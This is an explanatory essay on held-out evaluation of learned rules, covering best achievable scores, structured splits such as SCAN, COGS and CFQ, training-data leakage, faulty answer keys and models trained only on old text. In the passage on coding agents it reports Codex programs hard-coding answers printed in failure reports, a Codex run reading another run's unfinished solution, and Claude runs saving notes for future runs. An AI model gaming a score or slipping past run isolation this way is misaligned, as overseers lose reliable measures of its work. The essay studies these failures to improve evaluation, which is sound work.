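|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 50% | 50% | 29% |
| 3 | 100% | 60% | 50% | 11% |
| 4 | 100% | 90% | 50% | 3% |
| 5 or more | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0% |

With three visible entries, the learner can work out one of the five hidden answers and has an even chance of guessing each of the other four, so its average accuracy is 60%. With four, it gets every hidden answer right for 80% of the possible choices of visible entries and half of them right on average for the rest, so its average accuracy is 90%.

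If the test has three visible entries, a model that averages 60% has learned everything it can from the data and the affine assumption. Someone who compared it only with the informed observer would conclude that it had missed a lot. With five visible entries, a score of 60% would mean that the model had failed to use information those entries contain.

A model can also score higher than the best expected score by luck. With three visible entries, a learner that picks one of the two remaining functions gets all five hidden answers right half the time and only one right otherwise, so one perfect score means little. If a model gets perfect scores on many such tables, it must have had information that the visible entries do not contain. It might have favoured parity from the start or seen the answers.

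The middle yardstick depends on the class of rules the tester states. If all 256 functions are equally likely before any data are seen, the best expected score is 50% in every row. The tester therefore has to say which rules a reasonable learner would consider, and people can disagree about that. This figure is usually the hardest of the three to estimate for a trained network, because nobody has written down which rules its training favors.

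### When the informed observer also makes mistakes

Many rules leave some of the outcome to chance. Suppose the tester flips each answer in the parity table, including the hidden one, with an independent probability of 10%. The informed observer, who knows the rule but not which answers were flipped, is now right 90% of the time.

Noise hurts the learner more than the informed observer, because the learner has to infer the function from noisy entries. With seven entries visible, its best method is to choose the affine function that disagrees with the fewest of them. Any two affine functions disagree on at least four of the eight inputs, and so on at least three of the visible seven. The right function therefore still fits best if at most one visible answer is wrong, which happens 85% of the time. A wrong function sometimes gives the right answer for the hidden input too, so the learner predicts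 the parity correctly 87% of the time. Because the printed answer is itself sometimes wrong, the learner matches it 80% of the time, compared with 90% for the informed observer and 50% for guessing.

When the outcome is noisy, accuracy means little by itself. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, point out that 55% accuracy would be a striking success at predicting whether a stock will rise or fall, and a dismal failure at predicting the motion of a planet. They propose to measure how much of the possible improvement over a naive prediction a theory achieves, and call this its *completeness*:

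$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{error}_{\text{naive}} - \text{error}_{\text{model}}}{\text{error}_{\text{naive}} - \text{error}_{\text{best}}}$$

In one application, 179 students named the smallest certain payment that they would prefer to each of 50 lotteries with two possible outcomes. The naive prediction was the lottery's average payout, which had a mean squared error of 103.81. Cumulative prospect theory, which allows for the way people misjudge probabilities and treat losses differently from gains, had an error of 67.38, close to the best achievable error of about 65.58. The theory's completeness is therefore $(103.81 - 67.38)/(103.81 - 65.58)$, or 95%. The older expected utility theory had an error of 99.67 and a completeness of only 11%.

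Nobody knows the true rule behind people's answers, so Fudenberg and colleagues estimated the best achievable error with a lookup table. The table predicts the average training answer for each lottery. This works because they split the answers at random, so the held-out data contained new answers to the same 50 lotteries. The table defines 100% completeness, but it only memorises averages and cannot predict answers to a new lottery. High completeness therefore shows that a theory captures most of what prizes and probabilities can predict about answers to these lotteries, but not whether the theory is the right rule.

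Fudenberg and colleagues raise a related doubt about prospect theory, which has four adjustable parameters in their test and might be flexible enough to imitate the lookup table on many data sets. As Fudenberg and Liang (2020) argue, a good fit is weak evidence for a theory that could have fitted almost anything. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang measure a theory's *restrictiveness* by its average error on artificial data sets, so a theory scores higher the more patterns it could not have fitted. The affine class is restrictive in this sense, because seven visible answers can form 128 patterns and affine functions fit only 16 of them. The class of all 256 functions fits every pattern, so finding a member that fits is no evidence for the class.

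The result also depends on which score counts as the best. In the noisy parity table, the learner that matches 80% of the printed answers has used everything available to it, but its score is only about three quarters of the way from the guessing score to the informed observer's.

### Structure that looks like noise

When nobody knows the rule, it is hard to distinguish noise from a pattern that everyone has missed. Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan (2017), in *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?*, asked people to imitate coin flips and tried to predict the eighth flip from the first seven. Guessing 50% every time gave a mean squared error of 0.250, existing theories reached 0.249, and a lookup table of all 128 possible seven-flip sequences reached 0.243. The theories had therefore captured only about 15% of the available improvement. Without the table, their small gain over guessing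 could have suggested that there was almost nothing to predict.

A lookup table can miss structure too, because it includes only the features it is given. In the lottery study, Fudenberg and colleagues later sorted people into three groups by their answers to a few of the lotteries and built a separate table for each group. The error fell from 65.58 to 55.45, though the selection of people and lotteries was somewhat different. Some of what had looked like irreducible noise was predictable differences between people.

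Crutchfield and Feldman (2001), in *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed*, calculate how much extra randomness an observer sees by overlooking structure. They measure uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. Let $H(L)$ be the total uncertainty about a block of $L$ symbols, $h$ the true randomness per symbol, and $E$ the amount of information that the past of the sequence carries about its future. Once the blocks are long enough to reveal all of the structure, an observer who simply divides the total uncertainty by the length overestimates the randomness by

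$$\frac{H(L)}{L} - h = \frac{E}{L}$$

One of their examples repeats 1010111011101110 forever. Anyone who knows this pattern and the current position can predict every symbol, so $h$ is 0. An observer who collects blocks of 12 symbols sees 16 different blocks equally often, one for each starting position. That is 4 bits of uncertainty, or a third of a bit per symbol, even though the sequence isn't random.

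Another of their examples uses parity. A source produces two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they are the same, and then starts again. An informed observer can predict every third bit with certainty and has to guess the rest, which gives an accuracy of 67%. Someone who examines only single bits or pairs of neighbouring bits sees the same frequencies a fair coin would produce, however long the recording is. The pattern first appears in blocks of three, because blocks with an even number of 1s are twice as common as blocks with an odd number. A tester who estimated the best possible score from pairs would put it at 50%, and might suspect that the answers had leaked to a model that scored 67%.

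## How the choice of what to withhold changes the result

A held-out test can expose a wrong rule only if that rule gives a wrong answer to at least one withheld item, so the choice of what to withhold determines which wrong rules the test can detect. In the addition table, isolated blanks expose the learner that copies the nearest cell, but only a large blank block exposes the one that averages the neighbours.

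### Two-digit addition from stored steps

Each step of column addition takes two digits and a carry of 0 or 1 from the column to the right, and gives one digit of the answer and a carry for the next column. There are 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible steps. In *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, Seine Shintani used a baseline that stores every step in the visible sums and builds each new answer from stored steps. A second version also uses the fact that swapping the two numbers does not change the sum. Shintani tried both on the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, withholding different sums each time.

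| Withheld sums | Stored steps | Stored steps and swapping |
|---|---|---|
| A random 20% | 100% | 100% |
| Chosen pairs of ones digits | 0% | 85.0% |
| Chosen tens digits together with a carry | 0% | 70.1% |
| Sustained chains of carries | 0% | 0% |
| Sums whose swapped version is visible | 9.1% | 100% |

When a random 20% of the 10,000 sums is withheld, the visible sums almost certainly contain every step needed to solve the withheld ones. Each pair of ones digits occurs in 100 sums, and each step in the tens column occurs in 45 or 55. Even for a step that occurs in only 45 sums, the chance that all of them are withheld is less than 1 in $10^{31}$.

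On the random split, the baseline gets its perfect score by ordinary column addition, looking up each step it has stored. Because it has already seen every step, this split can't distinguish it from a learner that could work out a new one. The structured splits can distinguish them because they remove steps from the training data. A learner can fill some of these gaps by swapping the numbers, for example by using 8 + 7 for 7 + 8. Swapping doesn't help with chains of carries, because 58 + 67 and 67 + 58 have the same carries.

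Shintani tested trained networks by changing how the sums were written. A very small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, trained on all 10,000 two-digit sums and then answered 92.0% of them correctly, averaged over five training runs. When the same sums were written with three digits (049+007), its accuracy fell to 0.08%. This network learns separately what each position in the text means, and the new layout moves the digits to other positions. A random split of the two-digit sums could not have revealed the problem, because every withheld sum would have had the familiar layout. Adding the three-digit versions to the training data raised accuracy on them to 44.3%, but accuracy on the two-digit versions fell to 58.9%. With several other ways of encoding position, accuracy on the new layout stayed near zero.

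Tests on larger numbers revealed a shortcut. When two numbers below 100 are added, the hundreds digit of the answer is 1 if the tens column carries and 0 otherwise. "Write the carry in the hundreds place" therefore fits all 10,000 sums, but it fails on 201 + 760. Networks trained on both layouts behaved as if they used this shortcut. They got 0.7% of the three-digit sums that carry into the thousands right, and none of the others. When they produced the hundreds digit, their internal scores were much higher for the carry than for the true digit. Training on extra examples aimed at this error made the true digit score higher, while an equal amount of repeated old material did not.

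Even then, accuracy on three-digit sums was below 5%. The networks now often got the top two digits right but rarely the bottom two as well. Examples that taught the lower digits together with the correct upper digits raised accuracy to 54–70%, depending on the carries, compared with 31–42% for a control group. When a somewhat larger network got the top digits right, nearly all its remaining errors were in the tens digit alone. A last set of targeted examples raised accuracy on the hardest sums from 66.4% to 82.2%. These networks are tiny, and Shintani did not trace the full computation inside them, so the evidence for the shortcut comes from their answers and internal scores. Still, there were at least three separate errors, which could not have been distinguished from a single score near zero on three-digit sums.

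### Commands with a missing verb

Several language benchmarks use structured splits. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2018) introduced SCAN, in which a network translates commands into actions. For example, "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP, and "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP. The language has 13 words and 20,910 commands. Only 102 commands contain neither "and" nor "after". Each of the others joins two of those 102 using one of those words, which gives $102 + 2 \times 102^2 = 20{,}910$.

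Lake and Baroni trained many versions of recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time. The best version for each split scored as follows.

| Withheld commands | Best average accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random 20% | 99.8% |
| Those that need more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| All combinations with "turn left" | 90.3% |
| All combinations with "jump" | 1.2% |

A learner could pass the random split by storing the 102 simple commands and joining them, which would not take many examples. When Lake and Baroni trained a network on just 2% of the commands, every simple command in the test, whether alone or inside a longer one, also occurred in the training data, eight times on average. With 4% of the commands, the network reached about 93% accuracy. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) attributes this kind of success to fuzzy generalisation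 from similar examples.

In the "jump" split, the training data include every command without "jump", plus "jump" by itself. A learner can then follow "jump twice" if it has learned what "twice" does to any verb, but not if it only joins stored pieces, because it has no piece for "jump twice".

A simpler explanation for the high score on "turn left" is that the networks had seen its action, LTURN, in many contexts, since it also occurs in the answers to commands such as "walk left". One typical network made 45 errors on this split, all on joined commands that contained a plain "turn left" or "turn left thrice". It correctly translated "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". Someone who had learned what "turn left" and "and" mean would be unlikely to make that mistake, so even a high score on a structured split can come from something other than the intended rule.

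The length split withholds some word combinations as well as long sequences. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) points out that about 80% of the split's test commands include a phrase like "walk around left thrice", which never appears in training because it requires 24 actions alone. A network might fail because it stops too early, because it can't combine "around" with "thrice", or both. Lake and Baroni's results suggest both. When they prevented the best network from stopping before the correct length, its accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%, which still left many errors.

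Later work withheld combinations of familiar words. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) recounts that the SCAN researchers, with a colleague, criticised their own first findings and proposed new splits, including one that withholds every command containing "around right". The networks did better on some of these splits, but the researchers still concluded that the networks had not learned the rules.

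### Familiar parts in unfamiliar combinations

A network can also fail a structured split because some words are rarer in training than in the test. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) designed a split that keeps the frequencies of the parts similar in training and test but makes their combinations as different as possible. For example, the training data might contain "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and the test "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?"

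Their dataset, CFQ, has 239,357 questions with matching database queries. A program made them from 443 rules, so the researchers knew exactly which parts and combinations each question contains. If $p_k$ is the share of part or combination $k$ in the training data and $q_k$ its share in the test, the difference between the two sets is

$$\text{divergence} = 1 - \sum_k p_k^{\alpha}\, q_k^{1-\alpha}$$

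The divergence is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the sets have nothing in common. Keysers and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.5$ for parts and $\alpha = 0.1$ for combinations. With the lower value, a combination that is missing from training raises the divergence much more than one that is rare. Suppose one combination makes up 90% of a test and a second makes up the other 10%. If these shares are reversed in the training data, the divergence of the combinations is 0.15. If the first combination is missing from training, the divergence is 0.87.

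An algorithm then split the questions into training and test sets, aiming to make the divergence between their combinations of parts as large as possible while keeping the divergence between the parts themselves at 0.02 or less. Three kinds of network scored between 97% and 99% on random splits of CFQ, but averaged between 15% and 19% on the new splits. On SCAN, the same method lowered scores from almost 100% to between 1% and 6%.

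Between these extremes, the divergence of the combinations predicted accuracy on CFQ well, with an $R^2$ (the share of the variation in accuracy that it accounts for) of 0.81 to 0.88, compared with 0.11 to 0.22 for differences in length. On SCAN, accuracy stayed near 100% until the divergence reached about 0.2, so a test with a structured split below that level could have produced a nearly perfect score.

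*Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) adapted the method to questions that were not generated from known rules. The adapted version takes the parts and combinations from the structure of the answers and requires every part to appear at least once in training. The resulting splits can be much harder than ones that only withhold certain answer patterns.

| Withheld items | A wrong rule that fails | A wrong rule that can pass |
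|---|---|---|
| Random | Stores whole examples | Joins stored pieces |
| One word in every combination | Joins stored pieces | Puts new words into known patterns but cannot build new patterns |
| Longer answers | Stops near the longest length seen | Cannot use a new word |
| Very different combinations of matched parts | Relies on many stored combinations | Needs many examples of each word |

The last design detects many wrong rules at once, but a low score does not show which one the network used. Kim and Linzen (2020) also object that the design's training and test sets might not differ in any way a linguist would recognise. Their own benchmark, *COGS*, withholds combinations that a linguist can name.

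### New words and new sentence structures

In COGS, a network translates English sentences into logical formulas. For example, "A cat smiled" becomes a formula with terms for a cat, a smiling event, and the cat's role as the one who smiles. The training set has 24,155 examples, and the test has 1,000 for each of 21 kinds of gap in the training set.

In 18 of these kinds, the structure is familiar, but a word appears in a position it never held in training. For example, "hedgehog" is only ever a subject in training, and the test uses it as an object. The other three kinds need a new structure. In one, phrases like "on the plate" modify only objects in training, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate", and the test attaches them to subjects, as in "The cake on the table burned". The other two nest clauses or phrases more deeply than any training example does.

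Three kinds of network scored between 96% and 99% on a random sample but averaged 16% to 35% on the 21 gaps. They scored almost zero on the three structural gaps. Giving each new word 100 training examples instead of one raised the transformer's overall score from 35% to 63%, but not its score on the structural gaps. According to *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022), the other 18 gaps, which are word-based, only require filling fixed templates. A learner that fills templates could therefore handle those 18 without being able to build a new sentence structure.

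A model can fail on COGS because of how the formulas are written, even if it has learned what the sentences mean. *ReCOGS* (2023) reports that three incidental details of the notation have a large effect on scores. One is that COGS labels things by the position of a word in the sentence, so a longer sentence can need labels that never appeared in training. Kim and Linzen had considered this problem and found that only 0.5% of the errors on deep nesting had the right structure but the wrong labels, while in 90% the network stopped too early. Labels are therefore unlikely to have been the whole problem, although unfamiliar labels could also cause other kinds of error.

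Models can also rank differently on the three benchmarks. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) measured how similarly different tests rank the same models, with a value near 0 meaning little agreement. The value was 0.01 between the SCAN and COGS splits that withhold longer items, and 0.22 between the length and "jump" splits within SCAN. Some of this disagreement may be noise, because small chance differences decide the order when nearly every model scores close to zero. But a model's rank on one structured split can be a poor guide to its rank on another, even when both splits have the same name.

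### Whether a structured split is fair

Lake and Baroni raised an objection to their own "jump" test. The training data show only that "jump" by itself means JUMP. A person will assume that "jump" combines with other words the way "walk" does, but another rule that fits the same data ignores "twice" whenever it follows "jump". Even within SCAN, commands don't all combine the same way, since "right" can follow "walk" but not "turn left". The data determine the answer to "jump twice" only if the rule must treat "jump" and "walk" alike. On this view, a network that fails the test has failed to guess the rule the tester had in mind, but has overlooked nothing in the data.

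To check whether a little more evidence would help, Lake and Baroni added some combinations with "jump" to the training data and tested the network on the others. Accuracy was 38.3% with eight added combinations, 77.8% with 16, and 88.4% with 32. Eight combinations do not exclude every odd rule, but they are good evidence that "jump" behaves like "walk", and the network still failed on most of the others, so lack of evidence explains only part of the failure.

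The same objection applies to Shintani's change of layout. Nothing in the two-digit sums shows how to read a three-digit input. People know that a leading zero does not change a number's value, but they learned that convention elsewhere.

A common reply is that people make the necessary assumptions without being told, so it is reasonable to ask models to do the same. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, tested whether people do this, using made-up words that stood for coloured circles or for ways of arranging them. For example, "dax" meant a red circle, and "dax fep" meant three red circles. After studying 14 examples, 25 participants translated ten new instructions. They gave the intended answer 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% when the answer was longer than any they had studied.

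In another task, 29 people guessed the meanings of seven instructions without seeing any examples. There were no right answers, but the guesses had a lot in common. Eighteen people used one circle per word, 23 kept the circles in the order of the words, and 27 gave every instruction a different answer. These preferences cannot have come from examples, and they don't always help. In the first task, about a quarter of the errors came from treating every word as a single circle, including words that stood for an arrangement.

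The experiments support the claim that people share useful assumptions, but the participants were adults who had spoken a language for decades, while a network that starts with random weights has had no such practice. Lake and Baroni therefore gave a transformer practice at learning new words. On SCAN and COGS, they kept changing the words' meanings during training and gave examples of the current meanings, so the network had to work out each meaning from the examples instead of memorising it.

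| Test | Errors with ordinary training | Errors after practice with changing words |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, random | 0.00% | 0.02% |
| SCAN, "jump" | 99.27% | 0.22% |
| SCAN, "around right" | 51.13% | 0.04% |
| COGS, familiar structures | 6.08% | 0.87% |

The networks in both columns have the same architecture, so an ordinary transformer had the capacity to apply the rule on the "jump" split, but nothing led it to learn that rule rather than another. Kim and Linzen mention another network that solved this kind of SCAN split because its design treats words as interchangeable. In both cases, the researchers supplied an assumption that the visible data did not settle.

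That assumption helps with only some gaps in the training data. The practised network still got every test item wrong in SCAN's length split and in COGS's three structural categories. It did much better with longer answers in the coloured-circle task, where it had practised on many different sets of rules.

The ordinary transformer got 6.08% wrong, whereas Kim and Linzen's transformer had got about 59% wrong on the same 18 kinds three years earlier. Neither network had special practice, so the earlier result must partly reflect the details of that network and its training. A low score on a structured split is therefore weak evidence that a whole type of network can't learn the rule.

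All of these networks learned only from the benchmarks' training data. Text from the web probably contains "jump twice" many times, so removing the phrase from SCAN's training set does not withhold it from a language model trained on that text. In 2023, Lake and Baroni wrote, based on preliminary experiments, that recombining known parts was still a challenge, or at least an open question, for GPT-4.

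Whether a split is fair also depends on what people can do without help. Kim and Linzen tested up to 12 levels of nesting, although people seldom produce more than five and find deep nesting hard to follow. Their networks scored between 0% and 3% even on three to five levels, which people can understand, so the harder items do not explain the failure. The case for withholding every phrase attached to a subject is weaker. Kim and Linzen found 13 such phrases in a collection of speech addressed to children, compared with more than 100 attached to objects. Children do hear a few examples, then, and nobody had tested whether people could manage with none.

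The shared assumptions can also be wrong about the language. English speakers can turn "Jane shipped the cake to John" into "Jane shipped John the cake", but they do not turn "Emma donated the book to the museum" into "Emma donated the museum the book". COGS tests this change only with verbs that allow it. A learner that wrongly learned to apply it to every verb would still get full marks on those items.

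## When the held-out items are not really unseen

The bounds on a model's error rate hold only if its rule does not depend on the held-out items. *Leakage* is any route by which information about those items reaches the model or its developers before scoring.

### Copies in the training text

Many benchmarks are public, so the web text used to train a language model may include the test questions and their answers. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the model memorised an answer or the question was easy. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, avoided this problem by inserting test items themselves. They trained pairs of language models on the same English web text, but added extra material, including items from several benchmarks, to the training text of one model in each pair. They randomly assigned each item to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They also removed 7,540 web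 documents that matched the material, so that these counts would be accurate.

Because the items were chosen at random, the inserted ones were no easier on average than those left out, so the difference in accuracy between the two groups estimates the average of Feldman's measure of memorisation. In models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy of an item was enough to raise accuracy on three benchmarks: PopQA (factual questions), HellaSwag (choosing how a description continues) and PIQA (everyday physical knowledge). The models learned little about the tasks beyond the inserted answers. On items that had been left out, they mostly did no better than matching models trained without the inserted items, apart from small gains on PopQA and in some HellaSwag settings.

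The models even got worse at WinoGrande, which asks what a word in a sentence refers to. Its items come in pairs that are nearly identical, but a small difference reverses the answer. Models that had seen one item of a pair did worse on the other than on new items. A learner that copies the nearest example fails on parity for the same reason, because a small change to the input reverses the answer there too.

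Memorised answers could also depend on the format of the question. When Wei and colleagues inserted WinoGrande items into the training data as multiple-choice questions and tested them as sentences to complete, accuracy fell as the number of copies rose. A model trained on paraphrases of questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, failed on the original wording. However, models trained on paraphrased biographies of invented people could use the facts to answer new questions. Rewording a test item therefore exposes memorisation only sometimes.

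The effect of a given number of copies was weaker in models trained on 500 billion tokens and stronger in models with more parameters. Copies that appeared only in the first quarter of training had no lasting effect on the final model, while copies that appeared only in the last quarter had more effect than copies spread throughout. Commercial models are often larger, which increases memorisation, but they train on far more text, which reduces it. So we can't use the experiment to work out how much leakage has raised any particular commercial model's score.

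The simplest way to detect copies is to search the training text, but this requires access to it and can miss reworded items. Without access, a tester can check whether the model predicts the test items suspiciously well. On the largest Hubble model, such methods worked better when there were more copies, so they are least reliable for single copies. A tester can also compare the model's scores on older and newer benchmarks. Wei and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Li and Flanigan in which language models did better on datasets released before their training data ended than on later ones. Copies would explain this, but the newer datasets may also be harder. Some testers instead keep their items private, as the makers of the ARC puzzles do with part of their collection.

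### Near-duplicates and shared templates

If 3 + 4 is masked in an addition table but 4 + 3 is not, a model that has learned to swap the numbers can copy the answer without adding. Whether this counts as leakage depends on what the tester wants to conclude, since the masked entry is a fair test of whether the model has learned that the numbers can be swapped, but not of whether it has learned to add.

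Benchmarks that a program generates from templates contain many such near-duplicates. *MetroLLM-Bench* (Hendriks, 2026) tested language models as ticket-machine software for six metro systems. It used 717 of its 955 cases to generate training examples and held out the other 238, nearly all chosen at random. Of the 149 held-out cases with a defined start and destination, 90 shared both with at least one training case, and about a tenth shared them with 31 or more.

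A small model trained on these examples scored 91.3 on the part of the test that a program can mark, two points more than the same model without the training. The much larger GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 without this training. The overlap may not explain much of the small model's gain, because each case includes nearly all the facts the model needs. Comparing the gain on the 59 cases that had no match with the gain on the other 90 would help to show how much the overlap contributed.

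In 2024, two projects looked for memorisation by writing variants of GSM8K, a public collection of school arithmetic problems. GSM1k used new problems of similar style and difficulty. Some models did clearly worse on them, but the leading ones did about as well as on the originals. GSM-Symbolic kept the original problems but changed the names and numbers, and accuracy usually fell when the numbers changed. Either memorised answers or unreliable arithmetic could cause such a fall. Neither project controlled what the models were trained on, so the randomised insertions in Hubble are better evidence of how a copy in the training data affects a score.

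### Choosing between models on the same test

Developers can leak information about a test by using its scores to choose a model, even if the model was never trained on any of the items. Suppose 100 models guess at random on the same 100 yes-or-no questions. Each has an expected score of 50%, but the best of them will score about 62%. If the developers release that model and report its score, they have mistaken luck for ability, and the model will score about 50% on new questions.

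If the developers finish all $N$ models before they see any scores, we can correct for this. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every model that gets all $m$ random items right satisfies

$$\text{error rate} \le \frac{\ln N + \ln(1/\delta)}{m}$$

This bound is the same as the one for short rules, except that $\ln N$ replaces $k \ln 2$. For 1,000 items and 95% confidence, choosing among 1,000 models instead of testing only one raises the bound from 0.3% to 1%.

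The correction fails if developers use each score to decide what to try next. Suppose someone submits 400 random answer sheets for the 100 questions and learns only their scores. A random sheet typically has about four more or four fewer correct answers than 50. The person reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 50, so each answer now has about a 54% chance of being right. Taking the majority answer to each question across the 400 sheets then gets about 94% of the questions right, although the person has never read one. Testers can detect this problem by scoring the model on fresh items from the same source, and limit it by restricting how many scores developers see.

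### An agent that optimises the score

An automated agent can repeat this cycle of trying and scoring much faster than a person. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex worked on programs to label Quran recordings. The programs had to find which verses occur in a transcript and divide the transcript among those verses. The agents kept a change only if it lowered the score, which added up errors in finding verses, dividing the words and rejecting recordings that were not recitations. A program that rejected everything scored 2.

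In the first study, the agents could see their scores on the same recordings the researchers used for the final result. Over three runs each, Codex averaged 0.007 and Claude averaged 0.078. But the Codex programs contained 19 to 41 hard-coded verse numbers, and the Claude programs contained none. One Codex program had an entry that matched a single garbled transcript to its answer. The failure report made this easy by printing the correct verse numbers after every mistake, and the instructions did not forbid using them.

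The second study introduced the split into 151 visible and 107 held-out recordings. The researchers also removed the correct answers from the failure report, told the agents about the split, and isolated the runs from one another. No final program contained a hard-coded verse number.

| Average score (lower is better) | 151 visible recordings | 107 held-out recordings | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.069 | 0.121 | 0.052 |
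| Codex | 0.020 | 0.251 | 0.231 |
| Codex, ignoring one missed rejection | 0.020 | 0.085 | 0.065 |

Most of Codex's gap comes from a single error. The held-out set had only two recordings that were not recitations, and one Codex program accepted one of them, which added 0.5 to its score. Excluding that error, the Codex programs did better than the Claude programs on the held-out recordings. The Codex programs' extra tuning on the visible recordings brought little benefit elsewhere but did no harm. The researchers made four changes at once, so we can't tell which one stopped the memorising.

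The agents also found unexpected ways to carry information from one run to another. In an early attempt at the second study, a Codex run used a shared version-control database to read a Claude run's unfinished solution. Twice, Claude runs saved notes for "future runs" in their permanent memory. The researchers discarded the contaminated runs and started new ones in fresh folders without the test set.

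They later put the program with the best held-out score, 0.079, into production. They acknowledge that this score is no longer an independent evaluation because they used the held-out recordings to choose the program.

### Errors in the answer key

A score can also mislead when the answers are wrong. In the first study of the coding agents, two recordings had inconsistent labels, so submitting the answer key would have earned 0.008 instead of a perfect 0. Two Codex programs scored 0.005 and 0.006, better than the answer key. Both agents flagged one of the visible recordings as probably mislabelled, and human reviewers later agreed.

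A much more widely used test had a similar problem. SWE-bench Verified gives a model 500 real software problems and runs automated tests on the fixes it writes. In February 2026, OpenAI audited the 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4%, or about 82, had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems. Faulty tests are probably less common among the other 362 problems, because OpenAI audited the ones that models often failed. But a programmer who fixed every problem correctly could still lose up to 16% of the marks because of the faulty tests on those 82.

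A faulty test can favour a model that has already seen the answer. Suppose a fix passes a test only if it uses a function name that the problem description never mentions. A good programmer who picks another name fails, but a model that has memorised the original fix passes. Passing such a test is therefore evidence of leakage rather than skill.

### The calendar as a split

Some researchers train models only on text from before a chosen date and ask them about what came later, so that the models cannot have copied the answers from their training text. Bilder (2025), in *AI Like It's 1930*, proposed building such a model to see whether it could help researchers recreate later breakthroughs. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested a cut-off of 1911 to see whether a model could find general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

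*AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes a model that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900. Hla gave it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon. But it mostly failed, imitating the language of old physics books without connecting the observations.

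*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a larger model, with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens from before 1931. Levine and colleagues propose testing it on later inventions, such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935. They have already tested it on Python, a programming language from the 1990s, with a few example programs in the prompt. Even with 100 attempts per problem, it solved only problems that needed one simple line or a small change to an example. In one case, the example moved each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie wrote the reverse function by changing a plus to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests that talkie understands inverse functions, but the evidence is weak because the solution differs from the example by only one character.

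### Later text in old books

Levine and colleagues call models trained only on old text "contamination-free by construction", but they also report that talkie, which is supposed to know nothing after 1930, knows about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the Second World War and the division of Germany. Later text can get into the training data because library catalogues sometimes misdate books, and, as The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* explains, a book from 1925 may have a new preface in its 1960 edition. Modern AI systems transcribe scanned pages more accurately than older software, but Levine and colleagues found that they sometimes inserted modern facts. Talkie may also have picked up later knowledge when it was trained to hold a conversation, because a modern model judged its answers.

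Hla's models have similar problems. He notes in *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* that his standard base model "includes some post-1900 data", and he offers a stricter version without it. According to *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, his physics models were also built on a model with extra training on pre-1905 physics texts. Max Planck introduced energy quanta in December 1900, so those texts could have contained part of the answer. Hla writes that *GPT-1905*, a related model with a later cut-off, has information about Planck's early work but none about the photon.

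*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests for leaks with questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. If a model with a 1913 cut-off can answer a question about 1950, its training data probably includes later text. A right answer about 1850 doesn't show that the data is free of later text, because the model might have learned it from a modern history book. The test may also miss obscure leaks, since a modern language model helped to select the events and tends to choose ones covered in its own training data. A wrong answer can be evidence against a leak. In *TimeCapsule*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) trained a model on texts from 1800 to 1875, and it described a computer as a "hypertrophied lung", which suggests that it had not been trained on text about computers.

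*SciTBERT* (2026) describes a more cautious way to build such models. The researchers trained a separate model for each year from 2013 to 2025 and dated each document by the latest time it could have been written. They also made a new tokenizer for each year, because a tokenizer divides text into common pieces, and one built from later text could reveal which words would become common.

Telling a modern model to forget is much easier. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) includes a prompt telling the model that its memory ends in a certain year and that it has learned nothing since. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that such prompts don't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when a question is related to that knowledge only through cause and effect. For example, a model trained on text about a war that began after the cutoff year might predict a steel shortage without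 mentioning the war.

### Hints in the question

Even if all of a model's training text dates from before the cut-off, the prompt can still contain later information. Hla gave his model a thought experiment in which someone inside a closed lift can't tell whether gravity is pulling them down or the lift is accelerating upwards. This idea was an important step towards general relativity for Einstein, so the prompt already contained part of the discovery. Bilder proposes banning prompts that contain any information, terms or ideas from after the cut-off, which would rule this one out.

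Training can provide hints too. For *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, Hla rewarded the model for explaining why evidence such as the photoelectric effect contradicts the physics it had learned, so it was trained on the same kind of problem as the problems in the test. He also released the training checkpoint with the highest evaluation score, 0.58, so that score is biased upward in the same way as the best score among 100 guessing models.

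Without hints, the task may be impossible to solve from the texts alone. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that there was too little data before general relativity for anyone to derive it by generalising from observations. In 1894, for example, the astronomer Asaph Hall pointed out that gravity could explain the drift in Mercury's orbit if it weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. Both this rule and Einstein's theory fitted the drift, so choosing Einstein's theory required other assumptions.

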